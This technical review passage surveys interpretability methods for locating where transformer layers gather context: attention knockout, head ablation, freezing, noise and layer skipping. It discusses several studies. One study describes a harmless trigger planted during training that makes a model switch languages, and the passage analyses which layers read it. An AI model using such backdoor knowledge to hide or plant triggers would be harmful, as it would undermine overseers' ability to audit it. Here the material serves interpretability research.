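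A layer can bring in a lot of context even if removing one of its heads has exactly zero effect on the model's answer. Suppose a head in layer 10 copies a name from 2,000 tokens back, and a head in layer 20 can fetch the same name from the original position. Removing the head in layer 10 may leave the answer unchanged, even though that head changes the residual stream in every run where it is intact. To rule out that the layer brings in distant context, a researcher needs the earlier test for reach, which checks the layer's own output.

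## Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Attention knockout blocks only chosen links between tokens and leaves the rest of each head's attention in place. It is narrower than removing a whole head, which doesn't show which tokens the head's information came from.

### The procedure

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to find the layers in which the last token of a prompt picks up what it needs for a factual answer. To stop token $r$ from attending to token $c$, they change the mask that each head adds to its attention scores:

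$$M^{l,h}_{rc}=-\infty\qquad\text{for every head } h \text{ and every layer } l \text{ in a window}$$

As with the causal mask, the blocked weight becomes exactly zero, and token $r$'s other weights grow in proportion. The model computes everything else as usual. The researcher compares the probability of the original answer with its probability in an untouched run. Repeating the test with the window moved up one layer at a time gives a curve of how much blocking lowers this probability at each depth.

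Because the other weights grow, part of the damage can come from the unblocked tokens, as in the earlier three-token example. Blocking an equal number of unrelated tokens in the same layers gives some idea of how large that part is.

### Factual recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" and kept only those that each model completed correctly. This left 1,209 prompts for a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and 1,199 for the 28-layer GPT-J. The windows covered nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

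Blocking attention from the last token to the subject's name lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent, with the largest drops in the middle-upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 percent, and this happened in earlier layers. The last token seems to receive information about the relation before information about the subject. The subject mattered in the same range of layers whether it came before or after the relation in the prompt, so word order alone doesn't explain this sequence.

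The subject information comes mainly from the last token of the subject's name. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention to all of the name's other tokens in GPT-2, the prediction usually stayed intact. Its probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent when they left a different token of the name open instead.

The size of the main effects is less certain. Blocking the first position in the prompt does substantial damage whatever token is there. Attention sinks would explain this, since blocking a sink forces a large share of attention onto other tokens. When the first position was left unblocked, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40 percent rather than 60. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. These lower figures may be underestimates, because in many prompts the first position is part of the subject's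 name. The two peaks remained at different depths whether or not the first position was blocked.

### Choosing the window

Geva and colleagues repeated the test with windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. Wider windows did more damage, and the order of the two peaks stayed the same, except that in GPT-2, blocking attention to the relation one layer at a time had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that several layers process the relation, so blocking any one of them does little.

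Blocking attention over a wide window of layers detects reading that any of several layers can do, but it locates that reading less precisely. Suppose the last token reads the subject only in layer 22. Every nine-layer window centred on layers 18 to 26 includes that layer, so the curve dips at nine positions. Now suppose the last token could read the subject in any of layers 20 to 24. Blocking a single layer would then have no effect, because a window has to cover all five layers to do damage. Nine-layer windows do so only when centred on layers 20 to 24, so the curve dips at five positions. The dip is wider in the case with fewer reading layers, so we can't infer from a dip's width how many layers take part.

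### Leakage through relays

A knockout blocks one route between two tokens, but the same information may arrive by another. The last token may attend to the subject in layers below or above the blocked window. It may also get the information from another token, such as "owned", that has attended to the subject.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and limit it by blocking a range of layers, which makes it harder for the same two tokens to exchange information just outside the blocked layer. They also say that they were looking for critical links, and a link whose removal does severe damage is critical even if some information leaks around it.

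The second reply is sound for large effects, except that growing weights can cause damage. It doesn't help with small effects, because a link may carry a lot of information and still be dispensable. The first reply is only a partial remedy, because a window of any width still lets information pass through "owned". Neither step of that route is a direct link from the last token to the subject.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. They blocked the answer position from attending to the question in every layer, but all the other tokens could still attend to it. The tokens between the question and the answer, which are punctuation and the instruction to answer yes or no, can therefore absorb the question and relay it. This knockout measures what direct reading adds to the relayed information, not the model's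 total access to the question, so Abhinandan and colleagues don't expect accuracy to fall to chance.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) shows how complete the leakage can be. Its model, Laya, is a 28-layer encoder without a causal mask that chooses between answer options for a question about a text. Each option has a name and a description, with a marker token in front, and the model scores the option from the marker's final vector. In a version that had been trained further, blocking the markers from attending to the text in all 28 layers left accuracy unchanged at 90.3 percent. The model could hardly do so well without the text, so this null result doesn't show that the text is unimportant. The names, descriptions or question may have relayed information from the text to the markers, or the markers may have picked it up in two extra attention layers after the encoder, where nothing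 was blocked.

Extending a mask layer by layer gives a better idea of when the information arrives. If masking every layer from $l$ to the top does no damage, whatever the model needs from the source tokens has already reached other positions below layer $l$. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. A harmless trigger was planted during its training, so that nine tokens of Latin after an English text make it continue in French. They masked the trigger tokens and measured how far French words outscored English ones.

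Masking only the late layers had no effect, so a researcher who tested only those layers would have concluded that the model doesn't use the trigger. The preference for French weakened gradually as the mask extended back to layer 17. When the mask started at layer 0, the output stayed English no matter how many further layers the mask covered. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that layers 0 and 17 are the critical ones for attention to the trigger.

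Their mask replaces the stored keys and values of the trigger tokens with zeros, which differs from a standard knockout in two ways. First, a zero key gives a score of 0 rather than minus infinity, so the token still takes a share of attention but contributes nothing to the output. Second, the zeros affect every token that attends to the trigger, including the trigger's own tokens. The damage at layer 0 may therefore arise because the pieces of each Latin word can no longer combine, so it doesn't necessarily show that the last token attends to the trigger there.

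### Other models and other inputs

Abhinandan and colleagues used knockout to study why models answer less accurately when the question comes before the image. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes-or-no items, stopping the answer position from attending to one group of tokens at a time in all 36 layers. The table gives the change in accuracy.

| Tokens blocked from the answer position | Question before image | Question after image |
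|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text of the same length | +0.004 | −0.008 |

With the question last, the model's accuracy was 0.588, where chance is 0.5. The loss of 0.056 is therefore nearly two thirds of its margin over chance. The random blocks had almost no effect, so growth in the remaining attention weights is unlikely to explain the loss.

Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on whichever comes last, the question or the image. But later tokens can relay information from earlier ones, which complicates this conclusion for both orders. When the question comes last, its tokens have already attended to the image and may pass on that information, which would explain why blocking the image doesn't hurt performance. When the question comes first, the image tokens have attended to it, and the researchers show that this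 changes the image tokens' vectors. Blocking the image may therefore also cut off information from the question. The table does show that the same model, given the same content, reads directly from different places depending on the order. Because the block covered every layer, the results don't show at which layers this reading happens.

The relevant depth also varies between image models. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that models depend on to name and locate objects. These heads were mostly in the early to middle layers in LLaVA-1.5 and in the middle to late layers in InternVL-3.5. So if one model reads from an image at a certain relative depth, we can't assume that another does the same.

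For text, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, studying factual recall in 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* They set the whole attention output, or the whole MLP output, to zero at the last token of the subject's name for five consecutive layers, then counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked words were related to the subject. They also call their method knockout, although it doesn't block attention between particular tokens.

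Removing the early MLP outputs substantially reduced the count in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. This agrees with Geva and colleagues, who found that cancelling early MLP outputs in GPT-2 cut a similar count by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30 percent. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model based on it, removing early attention outputs also reduced the count substantially. This difference between models doesn't follow model families neatly, since LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention as well.

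This is evidence that the last subject token in Qwen models needs information from other tokens early on, but it doesn't show what information or which tokens. It may only need the earlier pieces of the name. A second test by Choe and colleagues again shows how much the number of layers matters. They garbled the subject, restored the correct vector at its last token, and left one layer's attention output corrupted. Corrupting even the most influential attention layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced recovery by only 8 percent, compared with 84 percent for an MLP layer. They suggest that attention can route information around a single missing layer.

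### Edge blocking and head ablation on the same model

Khan and colleagues used both knockout and head ablation on Laya, so their study directly tests whether the two methods identify the same layers. They wanted to know why the model often chooses an option by its name when the name contradicts the description. To create this conflict, they moved each name to the next option's description. They then counted how often the model chose the option that now carried the correct name, which they call the shortcut. The further-trained version took the shortcut on 66.9 percent of 320 such questions.

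Blocking each marker from its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 cut the shortcut rate to 16.2 percent. With the original names, the same block barely changed accuracy (90.0 percent instead of 90.3). Blocking the markers from the descriptions in those layers raised the shortcut rate to 86.2 percent. Six other kinds of link served as controls, and blocking them in any four-layer window changed the rate by at most 5.9 points.

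For head ablation, they replaced a head's output with its average. The methods located the effect as follows:

| Intervention | Layers with the largest effects |
|---|---|
| Markers blocked from names, four layers at a time | 14 to 19 |
| Markers blocked from names, one layer at a time | 16 (a drop of 41.2 points), then 13, 17 and 20 |
| One head removed, beneficial effects summed by layer | 15, 11, 12, 0 and 16 |
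| All heads in one layer removed | 12 (a drop of 12.2 points), also 0, 2, 10, 11 and 15 |

The methods all identify the middle of the network, but not the same layers within it. The clearest case is layer 16, where blocking one kind of link removes more than half of the shortcut, but removing all of the layer's heads lowers it by less than five points. This is probably because the markers receive information from both the name and the description in layer 16. These push the choice in opposite directions, and removing all the heads takes away both effects. The single-head results support this explanation, since layer 16 is among the layers with the largest effects both for and against the name.

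The effect at layer 12 may have a different cause, because head ablation changes the layer's output at every token and can therefore damage the vectors that the markers attend to a few layers later. Blocking attention from the markers to the names does not damage the vectors at the names. The figures for single heads come from a smaller sample of 80 questions and measure differences in score rather than choices, so small disagreements in the ranking mean little.

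A third method supports the knockout result. Khan and colleagues ran the model on the conflicting names but copied in the markers' vectors from a run with the original names. Copying them before layer 13 restored almost none of the correct option's lead, while copying them at layer 16 restored 70 to 90 percent. Copying the names' vectors worked well up to layer 15 and hardly at all after layer 20. Most of the information the markers need from the names must therefore reach them between those layers.

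Head ablation was also less selective. Removing any single head changed the shortcut rate by at most 8.8 points. On two sets of options not used to choose the heads, removing the top 40 lowered the shortcut rate from 75.0 to 40.6 percent, but accuracy with the original names fell to 74.7 percent. The knockout in layers 14 to 17 lowered the shortcut rate on the same sets to 19.4 percent with almost no loss of accuracy.

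Kulumba and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Gaperon-8B. Masking pointed to layer 17, but zeroing that layer's attention output didn't reduce the trigger's effect enough to confirm the masking result.

Khan and colleagues had predicted in writing that the markers would read the names in the first third of the network, so the result does not reflect their expectations. But the questions were synthetic and used only four sets of options, and the inputs averaged 101 tokens. The study is good evidence that edge blocking and head ablation can give conflicting results, but it provides little evidence about reading across long distances.

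### From reading to combining

A large effect from a well-controlled knockout shows that information moves from one token to another within a window of layers, and that the output depends on it. The last token of "Beats Music is owned by" needs both the relation and the subject, but if blocking attention to each has its largest effect at a different depth, that alone does not show that the later layers combine them.

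Plain addition can produce the same result. Suppose the subject adds 3 to the scores of "Apple" and "California", because both words are related to Beats Music. The relation adds 2 to "Apple" and "Google", because both are companies that own things. If these three words are the only candidates, the outcomes are:

| Blocked | "Apple" | "California" | "Google" | Probability of "Apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
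| Nothing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Subject | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Relation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Blocking the subject lowers the probability of "Apple" by 45 percent and blocking the relation lowers it by 42 percent. These effects are similar to those in GPT-2 and GPT-J, even though nothing in the example depends on the subject and relation together. The earlier test for combination gives 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0 for the score of "Apple". It gives 0.22 for the probabilities, but only because the softmax isn't linear. As with head removals, a test for combination should therefore use scores.

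Geva and colleagues have evidence that comes closer to showing that the model combines the subject and the relation. For 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the word that attention promoted most at the last token was the model's answer in at least one layer. This share fell to 30.2 percent when they blocked attention to the subject and 31.5 percent when they blocked attention to the relation. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so attention doesn't just copy the most prominent word. They propose that the last token takes in the relation and then acts as a query that extracts the matching fact. But a head could also promote owners for any company it attends to, regardless of the relation in the prompt. One could test this by keeping the subject, changing the relation from "is owned by" to "is based in", and checking whether the same heads now extract a place.

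Joint removals are informative even without a full test. Schaumlöffel and colleagues studied InternVL-3.5, which receives each image as a small overview and as detailed tiles. They replaced the tokens that cover an object with an average token. Accuracy at locating the object fell by 36.4 points when they replaced them in the overview, 9.7 points in the tiles and 61.4 points in both. They call this synergy, but the interaction term for removals is 61.4 − 36.4 − 9.7 = 15.3, so the overview and the tiles can partly replace each other.

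Blocking attention to a token also changes the weights on the remaining tokens, so a cleaner test leaves attention unblocked and varies what the two source tokens contain. Showing that a particular layer combines their information also requires measuring the interaction in that layer's own output, with its other inputs held fixed, because a later MLP may do the combining.

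## Disturbing earlier tokens and skipping layers

Researchers can also leave attention in place and change what the earlier tokens contain, or skip a layer. If they replace the vectors of all earlier tokens with noise at layer 20 and the model still answers correctly, the last token must have collected enough information before that layer. Such experiments are the main evidence for a two-phase account, in which the lower layers gather context and the upper layers process it.

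### Noise, freezing and swapping

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, proposed this account after testing four open models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, answered 194 questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", found the answers to 1,000 questions in passages from the SQuAD dataset, and summarised 100 news articles. These models did badly at arithmetic, so a fourth model, the mathematical Llemma-7B, added and subtracted single-digit numbers. The researchers intervened in four ways, without any further training:

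- Noise replaces the vector of every earlier token at layer $k$ with a random vector of the same length, or shuffles its entries. The layers above process the result as usual.
- Freezing copies every earlier token's vector at layer $k$ to all higher layers, so that those tokens get no further processing.
- Swapping replaces the vectors of one word with those of another word from a different prompt, such as "France" for "Italy".
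- Skipping attention leaves only the MLPs active from layer $k$ upwards.

Disturbing the earlier tokens with noise tests whether the current token has already collected what it needs, because it can get nothing useful from them afterwards. Freezing them tests only whether they are ready, since the current token can still read from them in every higher layer. If the model still performs well when they are frozen at layer 16, they were ready by then, but a head in layer 28 may still retrieve the answer from one of them.

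The table gives the approximate layer from which each model matched its normal performance.

| Task | Model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama2, Mistral, Yi | 15 | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 |
| Arithmetic | Llemma | 16 | last 10% of layers | never |
| SQuAD | Llama2 | 18 to 20 | 25 to 27 | 27 |
| SQuAD | Yi | 25 | never | never |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 30 | never | never |
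| Summaries | Llama2 | 20 | never | never |
| Summaries | Yi | top layers | top layers | top layers |
| Summaries | Mistral | close, but never | never | never |

The capitals task fits the two-phase account best. In almost every case, intervening below a critical layer reduced the model to near chance, while intervening above it did much less harm. The critical layer ranged from 8 for freezing in Llama2 to 25 for shuffling in Yi. In the swapping test, the model answered "Paris" when the researchers replaced "Italy" with "France" in the lower two thirds of its layers, and "Rome" when they did so in the top third.

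Swapping is also the cleanest of the four interventions, because the new vectors come from a normal run of the same model at the same layer. The swap is therefore good evidence that the model no longer reads the country's name from that word in the top third of its layers, though this evidence comes from a short question whose answer depends on one word.

The SQuAD results fit the two-phase account less well. Mistral tolerated freezing only from layer 30 of 32, and its performance never fully recovered from noise or skipped attention. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz still see two phases in the noise results for Mistral and Yi, because performance stayed at chance until between layers 15 and 23 and then improved sharply. That rise shows when the last token has collected enough information to answer some questions. Performance stayed below normal up to the top layers, which means either that the models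 were still collecting information they needed or that the noise harmed them in another way.

Noise may well do other harm because it also destroys the attention sink. It changes the first token's key and value, so a head that normally attends to that token and outputs almost nothing may now output a large random vector. Performance can then drop even if the model needed no information from the earlier tokens. Freezing leaves a sink intact once it has formed, which may partly explain why models tolerate freezing at lower layers than noise.

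### Skipping attention in arithmetic

Skipping attention reduced Llemma's arithmetic accuracy to chance at every depth tested. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model needs attention throughout its layers because every token in a sum is critical.

Their noise results don't fit this explanation. Noise in the last 10 percent of layers hardly affected Llemma's arithmetic, even though it makes the numbers in the earlier tokens as unreadable as skipping attention does. So skipping attention near the top probably hurt the model by removing something other than the numbers. Attention also processes the current token's own vector, and its output may include a constant part that later layers rely on, as in the earlier example of zero ablation.

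Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, separated these possibilities better in Llama-3-8B, which also has 32 layers. The model solved sums of three numbers between 0 and 100. The researchers first removed all information about the other numbers from each token in layers 0 to 14. They did this by replacing the token's vector with its average over many sums that have the same token in the same place:

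$$\tilde x_t=\mathbb E_{x'}\left[\,x_t^{l}(x')\;\middle|\;x'_t=x_t\right]$$

The average for a 42 in second place keeps whatever the model usually computes about a 42 there, but contains nothing about the other two numbers in this sum. From layer 15 on, the researchers let only the last token attend to the others, and then reduced the layers in which it could do so to just 15 and 16. In all higher layers, the last token attended only to itself and to the token that marks the beginning of the text. This reduced model still solved 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model had solved.

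Llama-3-8B can therefore add three numbers without attending to any of them in its top 15 layers. Llemma is a different model, but this result makes it doubtful that arithmetic itself needs attention to the numbers in every layer. When Mamidanna and colleagues also removed attention to the first token, performance collapsed, so skipping attention altogether could ruin arithmetic because it removes attention to that token too.

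Their result also complicates the first phase of the two-phase account. The tokens did not need to exchange information about the particular sum in the lower 15 layers, and the necessary reading took place within a few middle layers. The reduced model did worse on other operations, solving only 71 percent of the multiplications that the full model had solved. Simpler ways of isolating the tokens in the lower layers, such as letting each attend only to itself, failed much sooner. The researchers think this is most likely because the higher layers then receive vectors unlike any they normally process.

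Part of the damage from simply skipping attention sublayers may come from a mismatch in the scale of the vectors rather than from lost context. *Hopscotch* (2025) describes a method that learns which attention sublayers to skip and how to rescale the outputs of the rest. It skipped up to seven attention sublayers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an average loss of less than 3 percent, and the internal vectors stayed much closer to the original ones than with plain skipping. However, the learned rescaling lets the rest of the model adapt, as Voita and colleagues' pruned translation model did, so the original model may still have used the skipped sublayers.

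### Current and future tokens

A layer's output at one token can serve the prediction made at that token, or later tokens can read it through attention. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the two uses separately. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematical word problems, and skipped one layer at a time. For each skipped layer $s$ and each later layer $l$, they compared what layer $l$ added to the residual stream with and without the skip:

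$$E_{s\to l}=\max\frac{\left\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\right\rVert_2}{\left\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\right\rVert_2}$$

Here $h_l$ is a token's vector as it enters layer $l$ in the normal run, and $\bar h_l$ is the same vector in the run with the skip. If layer $l$ normally adds $(3,4)$ but adds $(3,1)$ after the skip, the relative change is $3/5=0.6$. The researchers took the maximum over all tokens and all ten problems because a late layer might be important only rarely. They also measured how much the skip changed the model's output probabilities.

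In a second version, they skipped layer $s$ only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the change only in the tokens after it. Any effect then has to travel through attention from the earlier tokens to the later ones.

| Effect of skipping a layer on | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers, all tokens | large | small |
| Output probabilities, all tokens | large | about as large |
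| Later layers, future tokens only | large | almost none, except from a few layers at the very top |
| Output probabilities, future tokens only | clear | much smaller |

A layer can change the prediction without affecting any later layer, so the first two rows do not contradict each other. Suppose layer 60 raises the score of "Apple" by 2 and no later layer responds to this. Skipping layer 60 then lowers the score by 2 but leaves the other layers' contributions unchanged. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the current prediction, in steps that depend little on one another, and does not compute intermediate results for later tokens to use.

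Converting the residual stream after each layer into a prediction provided further support. These predictions began to approach the final one at about the depth where the effect on future tokens disappeared. The pattern also appeared in the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

Using the maximum makes the small effects more convincing, because none of the tokens measured in the ten problems showed a large one, but it makes the large effects less convincing, because a single unusual token could produce them. Ten problems of one kind are also limited evidence for a claim about what half of a model does.

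Even if the pattern is general, the second half of the layers may still gather context. The test measures only what a layer supplies to other tokens, so it misses any context the layer collects from them. In the second version, the layer stays active at the future tokens where the researchers measure the effect. A head in layer 60 can therefore still copy a name from 2,000 tokens back at each of those tokens, even when the layer is skipped at earlier positions.

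Csordás and colleagues found that the late layers of Qwen3-8B had little effect on future tokens, yet the retrieval heads that Gema and colleagues rated most important in that model are in its late layers. Both findings can be correct, because a late head can fetch a fact for the current prediction without leaving information that later tokens use.

Csordás and colleagues tested reading more directly with an experiment they call residual erasure. After a given layer, they replaced a single token's vector with an average vector and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. In an arithmetic prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, all tokens were about equally important up to the middle of the model, and erasing them in later layers had little effect. The pattern for a two-step factual question was less clear, although erasure in the second half of the model again had minimal effect. These results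 support the two-phase account for short prompts in Llama, but they come from individual examples. Qwen models kept using the tokens in more of their layers.

One model, Qwen 3 32B, did not fit the description of the first half either. Its early layers seemed to work independently at each token, without building on what had been computed at other tokens. Information from earlier tokens began to flow in around layer 40, and a single layer moved most of it.

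One objection to all these experiments is that models might use the upper layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this with questions that require different numbers of steps and with mathematics problems of graded difficulty, using 20 examples at each level. For each question, they averaged the layer numbers, weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens. The average did not rise with difficulty. But like the measure it comes from, this average can't detect whether the late layers fetch more context for the current token on harder questions.

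### Protein models

The weak effect of late layers might be a by-product of predicting text from left to right. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) checked this by applying the layer-skipping test to models that process proteins as sequences of amino acids. They tested 26 models from seven families on 40 protein sequences. Only two of the families predict the next amino acid from the preceding ones. The others learn to fill in hidden amino acids and have no "future tokens" in the same sense.

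For those models, the researchers hid 15 percent of the sequence and skipped a layer at a random selection of hidden and visible positions. They then measured the effect at the hidden positions where they had not skipped the layer. In this test too, an effect can reach those positions only through attention.

Skipping late layers usually had little effect on other positions. In ESM2, a family of masked protein language models, the contrast between early and late layers was visible at 35 million parameters and grew with model size up to 15 billion. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on left-to-right prediction or on human language.

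The main exception was ESM3, which can also process a protein's three-dimensional structure. Skipping a layer in its first half changed relatively little at other positions, while skipping a middle-to-late layer had stronger effects. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers may mainly bring sequence and structure into a common form, because in roughly the first 60 percent of its layers ESM3 produces very similar vectors for a protein whichever input it receives. The other models that fill in hidden amino acids also had a range of early layers with weak effects. In these models, then, the most important exchange between positions does not simply start in the first layers and fade with depth.

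Siji and colleagues did not control for the length of the proteins. Their test shows that the late layers supply little to other positions but, like the original test, it doesn't measure how much those layers read from other positions.

### Truncating the context

If early layers collect only nearby information, removing distant text should leave their vectors almost unchanged. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this directly. They ran a language model on a variety of texts and recorded the residual stream at a token in each. They then shortened the text to the last one, five or ten tokens and recorded the stream at the same token again. For each layer they computed the similarity

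$$\cos\left(x^{l}-\mu^{l},\;\hat x^{l}-\mu^{l}\right)$$

where $x^l$ comes from the full text, $\hat x^l$ from the shortened one, and $\mu^l$ is the average vector over all tokens. Without subtracting the average, even unrelated tokens could look similar, because their vectors share a large common part. The square of the similarity gives a rough idea of how much of the content is the same, so a value of 0.9 means about 81 percent.

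With five tokens left, the similarity was much higher in the early layers than in the later ones. It fell gradually from layer 0 to about layer 10 and then levelled off, with a small rise in the final layer. Even with ten tokens left, it was normally not close to 1, so some information from farther back reaches the early layers. The researchers describe early layers as only softly specialised in local processing.

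Cutting the text to five tokens gave a much higher similarity than cutting it to one, even just after layer 0, so the first layer must already bring in information from nearby tokens. If the similarity were high in early layers simply because those layers had not yet changed the token's vector much, the two cuts would have given nearly the same result.

A reader disagreed in the comments. The curves for five and ten tokens fall in nearly the same layers, so information from five to ten tokens back appears to arrive at the same depth as information from the last five. The curve for ten tokens drops mostly in the early layers, which suggests that those layers also read from more than ten tokens back. One author replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, often within one sentence, and that the claim was about early layers reading less from 100 tokens back. The reader answered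 that the experiment should then have included longer stretches of text.

The reader's objection is sound. To show that nearby information arrives first, the experiment would need to keep, say, 10, 100 and 500 tokens and find that the curves fall at different depths. The published curves fit a simpler account, in which the first ten or so layers gather context from all distances and nearby tokens matter more. Specific claims about the higher layers are also hard to test this way, because a difference there may come from something an early layer brought in, which later layers may have amplified.

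Similarity also varied widely between kinds of tokens, which the averages don't show. With ten tokens left, it was extremely high after layer 0 for pieces of words and much lower for punctuation. A piece such as the end of a long name means little until the model has joined it to the preceding pieces, but the model can start collecting information about a clause at a comma immediately. Some of the difference for punctuation may come from the method, because a full stop near the beginning of a text sometimes acts as an attention sink, and shortening the text can turn an ordinary full stop into one.

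*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied words that Llama2-7B splits into two tokens. It transferred the output of single components between runs on words that share their last token but not their first. Transferring the attention output of layer 1 closed 53 percent of the gap between the two runs, more than any other single component. The effect was about eight times smaller for pairs of ordinary words. This is causal evidence that a very early layer plays a large part in joining adjacent tokens, but it doesn't rule out that the same layer also attends to tokens much farther away.

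### When a robust layer still integrates context

As with the removal of single heads, a layer can bring in context on every run and still be dispensable. Noise at layer 20 stops a head in layer 25 from copying a name, but the answer doesn't change if a lower layer has already copied it. If noise at layer 20 leaves the answer unchanged, the layers below had collected enough information for the task, but the higher layers may still collect context too.

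The layer from which earlier tokens can be frozen depends on the task. Mistral could still name a capital when freezing began at about layer 15, but it could find an answer in a passage only when freezing began at layer 30. This difference suggests that the boundary between gathering and processing is not a fixed feature of the model. The arithmetic and capital questions are also very short, so they don't test what upper layers do with thousands of tokens. On long texts, the late heads that Gema and colleagues removed were necessary for retrieval.

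Some of the samples were too small to detect modest losses, so "matches normal performance" can include a small decline. If a model names 90 percent of 194 capitals correctly, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The summaries covered only 100 articles.

Other methods place context gathering at quite different depths. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds broad mixing only in the early layers, from the first layer alone in some models to about the first 20 percent of layers in others. Strong attention sinks then largely halt this mixing. This conclusion relies on a measure of how widely heads spread their attention, so it could miss a few late heads that read one distant token precisely.

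*Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes a more gradual process, in which tokens pass distant information to their neighbours layer by layer. It uses this idea to save computation by not updating earlier tokens in the upper layers, much like Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's freezing. If this is right, freezing should do no harm once nearby tokens have absorbed the distant information.

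*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) calls language models "early statistical guessers and late contextual integrators", which sounds like the reverse of the two-phase account. Its evidence is that early layers rank common words highest, and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. But the right word can appear late even if the information behind it arrived early, because the MLPs may need many layers to turn that information into a prediction. The two accounts therefore conflict only if integrating context means bringing it in from earlier tokens, rather than using it to choose a word.

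## Redistributing attention while the head stays active

Researchers can also leave every token's vector intact and every head active, and change only how much weight a head gives each token. This tests whether it matters which tokens the head attends to, whereas ablation tests whether the model depends on the head's output.

### Three ways to change the mixture

The first method adds a bias to the attention scores before the softmax. If $s_{ij}$ is the usual score, $F$ the set of favoured tokens and $\delta$ the size of the bias, then

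$$a'_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(s_{ij}+\delta\,[\,j\in F\,]\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(s_{im}+\delta\,[\,m\in F\,]\right)}$$

The same bias moves different amounts of attention in different heads. If the favoured tokens had a total weight of $f$, a bias of $\delta$ changes it to $fe^{\delta}/(1-f+fe^{\delta})$. With a bias of 1, a total of 0.20 becomes 0.40, but 0.90 only becomes 0.96.

The second method takes a share $p$ of the attention on the sinks $S$ and gives it to a set of target tokens $T$, in proportion to the attention they already receive:

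$$a'_{ij}=\begin{cases}(1-p)\,a_{ij} & j\in S\\[2pt] a_{ij}\left(1+p\,\dfrac{\sum_{k\in S}a_{ik}}{\sum_{k\in T}a_{ik}}\right) & j\in T\\[2pt] a_{ij} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The third method replaces the whole pattern, either with uniform weights or with the head's average weights over $N$ texts:

$$a'_{ij}=\frac1i\quad\text{or}\quad a'_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{x}a_{ij}(x)$$

Replacing a head's attention weights with uniform ones removes all selection among tokens. Replacing them with their average across texts removes only the head's response to the particular text and keeps patterns that depend on position, such as attending to the previous token.

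With all three methods, the head still reads this text's value vectors and writes a mixture of them. Zero ablation removes that mixture, and mean ablation replaces it with a constant. Moving an amount of attention $\varepsilon$ from token $s$ to token $t$ changes the head's output by exactly

$$\Delta\,\text{head}(i)=\varepsilon\,(v_t-v_s)\,W_O$$

In the earlier three-token example, moving 0.42 of the attention weight from the first token to the second raises the output from 0.67 to 2.31, while moving it to the third lowers the output to −0.21. If two tokens have nearly identical value vectors, moving attention between them barely changes the output, even in a head the model needs. Such similar value vectors may be common in late layers, where many tokens carry information from the same context.

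A sink with a value vector near zero adds almost nothing to the head's output, so moving its attention to the other tokens, in proportion to the attention they already have, only makes the output larger. If the sink had 0.9 of the attention and the fraction moved, $p$, is 0.6, the output becomes 6.4 times as long. An effect of such a shift may therefore come from the larger output, even though the relative weights of the other tokens have not changed.

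### A bias towards function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya used a bias to test whether a model uses context better when it attends more to articles, prepositions and punctuation. These function words occur every few tokens, so they might form a chain of relays, each collecting the context around it.

They added the same bias in every layer and head, at four strengths from 0.1 to 2. The results differed between models:

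| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant improvement (at best 0.33 points) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | no significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | harm at every strength, up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | average gain of 1.6 points at 10 to 30 tokens, average loss of 0.3 at 40 to 90 |

At the strongest bias, attention to function words rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-1B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive.

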